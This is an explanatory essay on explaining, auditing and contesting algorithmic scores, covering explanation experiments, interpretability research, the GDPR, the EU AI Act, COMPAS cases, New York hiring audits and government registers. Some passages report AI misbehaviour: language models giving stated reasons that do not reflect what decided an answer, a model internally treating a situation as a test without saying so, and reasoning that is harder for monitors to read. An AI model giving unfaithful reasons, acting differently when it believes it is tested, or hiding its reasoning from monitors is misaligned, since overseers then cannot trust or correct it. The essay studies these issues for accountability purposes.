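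COMPAS is a weak test of this claim because, by Rudin's own account, experts designed it by hand and people could read it if the company published it. The comparison shows that a secret model need not be more accurate, but it is little evidence about complex models. The grid project is better evidence, though it is only one project. In the contest to predict Dutch births, complex models did much better than predictions based on only a few demographic facts, although a readable model could have used more facts. Complex models also have a large advantage with images. Rudin had never come across a high-stakes problem that required a black box, but a specialist in readable models is probably better at building them than the average agency. Rudin accepts that readable models can take more expertise and computing power.

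Rudin proposes banning opaque models wherever an equally accurate readable one exists. A less strict proposal would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same problem. This is easier to defend because it would be a small burden and would show how much accuracy would be lost by using a readable model. A hospital or court could ask a vendor for these accuracy figures without waiting for a law. But a readable model still needs testing, as Amsterdam found.

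### Agreement with right and wrong advice

An explanation helps someone make a decision if it leads them to accept good advice and reject bad advice. In early studies, people often decided better with an AI that explained itself than they did alone. But *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in these studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. Anything that made people defer to the AI more would have improved their results, and always following it would have improved them further.

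Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered reasoning questions from a law-school admission test. Some worked alone. Others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some of these also saw an explanation. The explanations were highlighted phrases for the reviews and short arguments written by an expert for the reasoning questions.

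For the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and adding an explanation made no real difference (88%). The explanation made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct, and the gains when the AI was right roughly cancelled out the losses when it was wrong.

In one version, the program also highlighted evidence for the other answer when its confidence was low. This made people less likely to follow doubtful advice, but they were no more accurate overall. When an expert chose the highlights, 70% of people found the AI's help with the beer reviews useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence. A court or hospital could easily be misled if it asked its staff whether explanations helped.

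The book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged a review, people who saw an explanation were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could judge these particular reviews correctly on their own, so they may have noticed the AI's mistakes and become more cautious.

### Explanations that are easy to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people ignore explanations when checking them is too much work. They tested this with 731 people using mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and an AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted, and this route went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

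Highlighting the route made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions in the largest mazes, 50 squares wide, but had no clear effect in mazes 10 or 25 squares wide. People can easily solve a small maze themselves, so highlighting saves them less work. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help in mazes of any size, presumably because following them was tedious. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned 50 cents for each correct answer instead of one cent.

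When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody followed the wrong suggestions. Only 15 people saw this version, but the result suggests that people will reject bad advice if the mistake is obvious. By the earlier calculation, a good explanation makes a check more worthwhile because it reduces the effort of checking or increases the share of errors caught.

People can rarely check a predictive score directly. A loan officer who learns that debt added 0.30 to an applicant's risk can check whether the debt exists, but not whether the applicant will default. An explanation could therefore help someone find a wrong entry, such as the pets' prescriptions in Kathryn's NarxCare file, if it mentioned that entry. It would be much less useful for deciding whether a 60% risk should have been 40%.

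Developers have more to gain from explanations, because they can look for features that make no sense. Rudin describes researchers who found that their X-ray model was using the word "portable" in the images, which identified the type of machine and had nothing to do with the patient's body. An explanation that highlighted the word would make the fault easy to see.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

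Newer studies often use language models to put explanations into ordinary sentences. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Martens and colleagues in which people found a written account of SHAP credits more convincing than the credits alone in 93% of cases. The written accounts also tended to improve people's understanding of the model considerably, but did not change how often people agreed with it.

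Marusich and colleagues' own experiment is closer to the use of predictive scores than the mazes or reviews. They asked 320 people to predict whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Each participant judged 20 cases with a prediction from GPT-4o. Its predictions were right about two thirds of the time for students and about three quarters of the time for income. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

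None of the explanations had a clear effect on accuracy, but they did make people follow the predictions more often, whether the predictions were right or wrong. With only 40 people for each combination of task and explanation, the experiment could have missed a small effect on accuracy. Still, it doesn't support the hope that clearer writing will solve the problem Bansal and colleagues found.

How much explanations help depends partly on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared several kinds of help and found that explanations from a language model worked best for logic problems in words. This fits the maze results, since a reader can check an argument's steps against the question. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, cites earlier research in which highlighting the words behind an AI's verdict did little to help people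 judge whether a claim was true and could lead them to rely on demonstrably wrong advice. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) also describes the evidence as mixed, with explanations sometimes reducing overreliance and sometimes increasing agreement with the AI whether or not it is right.

Other kinds of help may work better for scores. In a 2024 study, Marusich and colleagues found that people made better decisions when they saw how uncertain a prediction was than when they saw the prediction alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an experiment in which people accepted wrong advice less often when the design forced them to think, for example by making them wait for the explanation. But they also accepted correct advice less often, and they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

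### Reasons from language models

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites research showing that the reason a language model gives for a prediction may not reflect what determined it. The paper also cites a study in which models correctly judged whether software had security flaws but often supported their verdicts with invented or uncheckable reasoning. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the stated reason is the real one.

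Marusich and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same 116 cases with instructions to explain its predictions neutrally, persuasively or extremely persuasively. Its prediction stayed the same in 111 cases, while the strength of the argument changed with the instruction. Readers therefore could not infer from a forceful explanation that the prediction was more likely to be right.

An office can partly test a stated reason without looking inside the model. If a model recommends refusing a claim and the stated reason is a missed appointment, staff can delete the record of it from the file and run the case again. If the model still recommends refusal, the missed appointment was not necessary for that result, though it might have been sufficient. The office would have to repeat the test on many cases to learn whether the model's stated reasons are generally reliable.

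Researchers are also trying to read a model's internal activity directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method from the AI company Anthropic:

1. One copy of a language model turns the numbers inside the original model into a written description.
2. A second copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description.
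3. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is accurate.

The idea is that a description must contain information about the original numbers to allow an accurate reconstruction. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test, although its written output did not mention this. But the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these findings with other methods.

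In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team reported that explaining a model's mechanisms completely had proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A Google DeepMind team had made a similar change a year earlier (Smith and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Translating a model's internal activity into text has been more successful, and Anthropic uses such tools for monitoring, but its interpretability team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

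Lindsey adds that a model's written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Some researchers are more optimistic about understanding the mechanisms themselves. Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most neurons, the small computing units of a network, even in models with trillions of adjustable numbers. In one older image-recognition network, researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret. In the companion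 study *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that they could describe neurons concisely and predict when they would be active. If this holds up, developers could find faults in large models more easily, but they would still have to work out how the neurons combined to produce one applicant's score.

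## Laws that require reasons, audits and registers, and their results

Lawmakers and courts have tried requiring institutions to give reasons for their decisions, commission audits and list their systems in public registers. Without these requirements, institutions can leave a score unexplained and untested. Researchers know a fair amount about who has published the required documents, but very little about whether decisions have improved.

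### The right to reasons in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions made by a computer alone that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A company may still make them in some circumstances, for example when a contract requires it or the person has explicitly agreed. In those cases the person can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. The GDPR also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

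Because Article 22 covers only decisions without real human involvement, a credit agency could argue that it merely calculated a score and the lender made the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU rejected that argument in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) notes that the Court did not address whether people may test the system that scored them.

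The field studies found wide variation in how strongly staff draw on a score. An institution that has never measured this in its own staff may not know whether Article 22 applies.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what the reasons must contain in a case about a phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian operator had turned a customer away because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet had to describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer could understand which of their data it had used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough. The Court suggested that the company could say how far different data would have changed the result.

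That suggestion amounts to a counterfactual explanation. The duty to say which data the company used helps more with finding mistakes, since people can recognise a debt that isn't theirs. Neither would show the customer how often the score is wrong. The customer had already won a final judgment in Austria and was trying to enforce it when the case reached the Court, and few people would go that far over €10 a month.

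The EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation that applies even when a person makes the final decision. It covers serious decisions based on systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used for hiring, credit, public benefits and criminal justice. Someone who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

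The Act originally scheduled the rules on these systems to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main obligations to as late as December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply, and the Dutch inspectors gave 2030 as OxRec's deadline. Even the original timetable would provide only four months of experience for judging the new right.

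### Secret scores in American courts

In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing COMPAS scores that rated him high risk. Loomis argued that he could not properly challenge the scores because the developer kept its method secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let courts keep using COMPAS, partly because defendants could check the answers and public records that went into their scores.

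The court added the condition that judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required reports that contain a score to warn judges that the method is secret, that the score describes groups and not individuals, that nobody had validated the tool in Wisconsin, and that some studies had raised concerns about how it classifies minority offenders.

Checking the inputs would reveal a conviction that belonged to someone else, but not a badly chosen weight or a software fault like OxRec's swapped formulas. A judge who reads the warnings learns that a score may be wrong but still doesn't know whether it is too high or too low.

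In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Canada's Supreme Court held that the prison service had breached its legal duty by using risk tools on Indigenous prisoners without enough evidence that the tools were valid for them. The ruling gives a prison service a reason to collect such evidence. The Wisconsin court required less, allowing the score to remain in use with a note that the evidence was missing.

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 22. Lenders must tell rejected applicants which factors counted against them, such as a high debt-to-income ratio. Stewart objects that applicants can't test whether correcting a disputed debt would change the decision, though they can get their credit reports and dispute the entries. Colorado passed a broader law on automated decisions in 2024 but delayed its start date the following year. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department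 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### New York's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have the tools independently audited every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most-selected group to get an impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

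Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants. In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work. They found reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 audits in 44 reports after more than a year of searching. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit, although more than 98% use applicant-tracking software, which often has automated features.

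These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. Since each employer judges this for itself, an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers it exempt or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

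An employer may also have a financial reason not to publish. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case based on a bad audit could cost much more.

This may be one reason why the published results look good. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, which may be no worse a result. If 4% of ratios fell below 0.8 at random, an audit with 17 ratios would have an even chance of containing at least one.

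Missing data make both figures uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out. If a tool selected *s* of a group's *n* known applicants, and another *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from *s*/(*n* + *x*) to (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). In the example above, suppose 50 more people applied without giving their sex. If all of them were women, the impact ratio for women would fall from 0.8 to 0.53 if the tool rejected them all, or rise to 1.2 if it selected them all.

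Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits, which rest on a deliberately extreme assumption, wherever an audit gave the number of unknown applicants. They found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants were split among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure was 28%.

Some audits hardly examined the tool. Auditors are allowed to use test data when there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports did so. In some of these, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores favour no group on average, so this method would tend to produce good ratios even for a very biased tool. Other auditors pooled data from several employers, and readers often couldn't tell how much came from the employer that posted the report.

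The city did little to find these problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. City officials had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the responsible department. Complaints were likely to be rare anyway, because applicants who don't know that a tool has scored them have no reason to complain.

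The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement may improve.

### Registers in California and the Netherlands

A 2023 California law requires the state to list the automated systems that its agencies use in important decisions about people. In the first survey, 198 of 204 agencies replied and none reported a high-risk system, according to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2025). The agencies that replied included the corrections department, which had used COMPAS for years. They also included the employment department, whose fraud-detection system had paused benefits for 600,000 people over Christmas 2020, according to Johnson's *California Admits Using High-Risk AI*.

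The next year, officials questioned agencies about their answers. The department's second *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) lists six systems in use:

| System | Use | How people can challenge the result |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Choosing rehabilitation programmes for prisoners | Staff can override the score |
| California Static Risk Assessment (CSRA) | Deciding priority for education, access to re-entry programmes and level of parole supervision | Appeal to the county that supplied the criminal record |
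| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Recommending penalties for parole violations and whether to end parole | Staff can override the recommendation |
| Proctorio | Flagging possible cheating in online exams | Students can appeal |
| Turnitin's AI detector | Estimating whether AI wrote a student's work | Students can appeal and present evidence |
| Thomson Reuters Fraud Detect | Rating unemployment claims by risk of fraud | Claimants can send documents, then go before a judge |

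The increase from zero to six came largely from better questions, since agencies had used several of these systems for years. That is encouraging because interviews are a fairly easy way to improve a register. But agencies still classify their own systems, and the law exempts the courts and the University of California. New York City also relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, a practice that state auditors criticised in 2026, according to City & State (2026).

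The new register reveals that the corrections department cannot change an automated score from CSRA, which predicts whether someone will face a felony arrest within three years of release. Prisoners who want to appeal must write to the county that reported their criminal history. The county may be able to correct a wrongly recorded conviction, but it cannot fix a fault in CSRA's formula.

The register describes how agencies check their systems but gives no error rates for any of the six. The department tests whether the parole software recommends the response that the rules prescribe. This can find software faults but doesn't show whether the rules work. The department also calls CSRA a "second opinion" on COMPAS, but both use the person's criminal record, so a mistake in the record could affect both scores.

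The Dutch register also has gaps. Dagblad010 reports that it still lacks an algorithm the benefits office has used since 2022 to find parents who may need help. An entry would have told parents that the algorithm existed, but probably not that fraud staff could read the notes from their conversations.

### A right to evidence

Stewart argues that laws focus too much on explanations. A person told that their risk score was 0.73 still can't check how it was calculated, compare it with other people's scores or find out what would have changed it.

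To support this argument, Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Stewart counted a case as won if it led to a judgment against the organisation, a settlement of at least $50,000 or a similar result.

| Access to evidence about the system | Won | Lost | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among resolved cases, people with some access won 93% of the time, compared with 9% for people without it. The quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference. Four people received detailed explanations but no evidence, and all four lost.

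Stewart accepts that this doesn't prove that access helps people win. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and people with strong cases may be more likely to obtain evidence. Some of the difference may also come from how borderline cases were coded. Stewart recorded partial access if the person could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if their claim was vague. A person with a specific claim would be more likely to win anyway.

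The argument for access doesn't depend on these figures, though. It is unfair to ask someone to prove a mistake while withholding what they would need to prove it, even if most people who looked would find no mistake. Stewart proposes the following procedure:

1. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, the person asks for access to the version of the model that made it.
2. They enter up to 50 altered versions of their data and see the resulting scores, but not the model's inner workings.
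3. If a change that should not matter makes a large difference, they can appeal, and the organisation must justify the difference.

In Stewart's example, a hiring program rejects Maria, who is 58, because she scores 0.42 and the pass mark is 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to explain why a more recent graduation date made her a better candidate. The applicant chooses what to test, as in a similar proposal by Huang and Grote.

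Such tests show how a model responds, but not whether its predictions are right. If a benefit claimant finds that being young raises their fraud score, someone with outcome records still has to check whether young people commit more fraud.

### Objections

The first objection to such rights is their cost. Stewart compares them with disputes over American credit reports. Among 200 million consumers, there are about 8 million disputes a year, which cost $5–10 each, or $40–80 million in total. Testing could cost more, because someone who has just lost a job or a home is more likely to ask for it than an average consumer is to dispute a credit report. Organisations would also have to keep old versions of their models, which could add to the cost. This is a good reason to start with the most serious decisions, as Stewart suggests.

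Companies also object that disclosure would reveal their trade secrets. Katyal argues in a 2019 law review article, *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, that such secrecy prevents civil rights law from dealing with discrimination by algorithms. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice compromised by requiring a company that claims secrecy to give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. This protects genuine secrets, but Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* points out that it adds to regulators' work.

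Stewart's tests would not disclose any code, and the limit of 50 is meant to stop people from reconstructing the model. The limit would not protect a simple model, because a score that adds 13 weighted facts to a starting value has only 14 unknown numbers, and someone who saw exact scores could work them all out from 14 well-chosen tests. But when a formula that simple affects someone's liberty, there is a strong case for publishing it, as OxRec's developers did.

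A fraudster could use the tests to learn how to avoid detection, so Stewart would let only licensed representatives run them on fraud scores. Organisations might also cheat by programming a model to behave better when tested, as some carmakers did with emissions. Regulators could look for this by submitting unannounced tests and comparing the results with real decisions.

The best-supported objection is that organisations will comply only on paper. In New York, an audit of random scores can satisfy the formal requirement while revealing nothing about the tool. Stewart replies that regulators can repeat a test to check whether the organisation reported it honestly. This helps only if regulators repeat the tests, and New York's officials missed most of the possible problems in documents that were already public.

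Katyal would also protect whistleblowers, who can reveal what official documents leave out, such as the lawyers' warnings in the Dutch benefits scandal and Horizon.

### Compliance and better decisions

Even perfect compliance with a law would not show that it had improved decisions. A useless hiring tool can pass an honest bias audit, and a lender can truthfully explain a score that predicts the wrong outcome.

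Low compliance doesn't show that a law has failed, either. Suppose 40 of the 391 employers in the students' search had dropped a biased tool to avoid publishing an audit. Their applicants would be better off, but the students would have found no report and could not have told these employers from those that ignored the law. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether Local Law 144 has reduced or increased discrimination.

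To find out, researchers would need to know which tools employers used before and after July 2023, whom they hired and how those people performed. They would also need data on similar employers elsewhere for comparison, because hiring changes for many other reasons. A city could make this much easier by applying a new requirement to a randomly chosen half of large employers a year before the rest and collecting the same hiring records from both groups.
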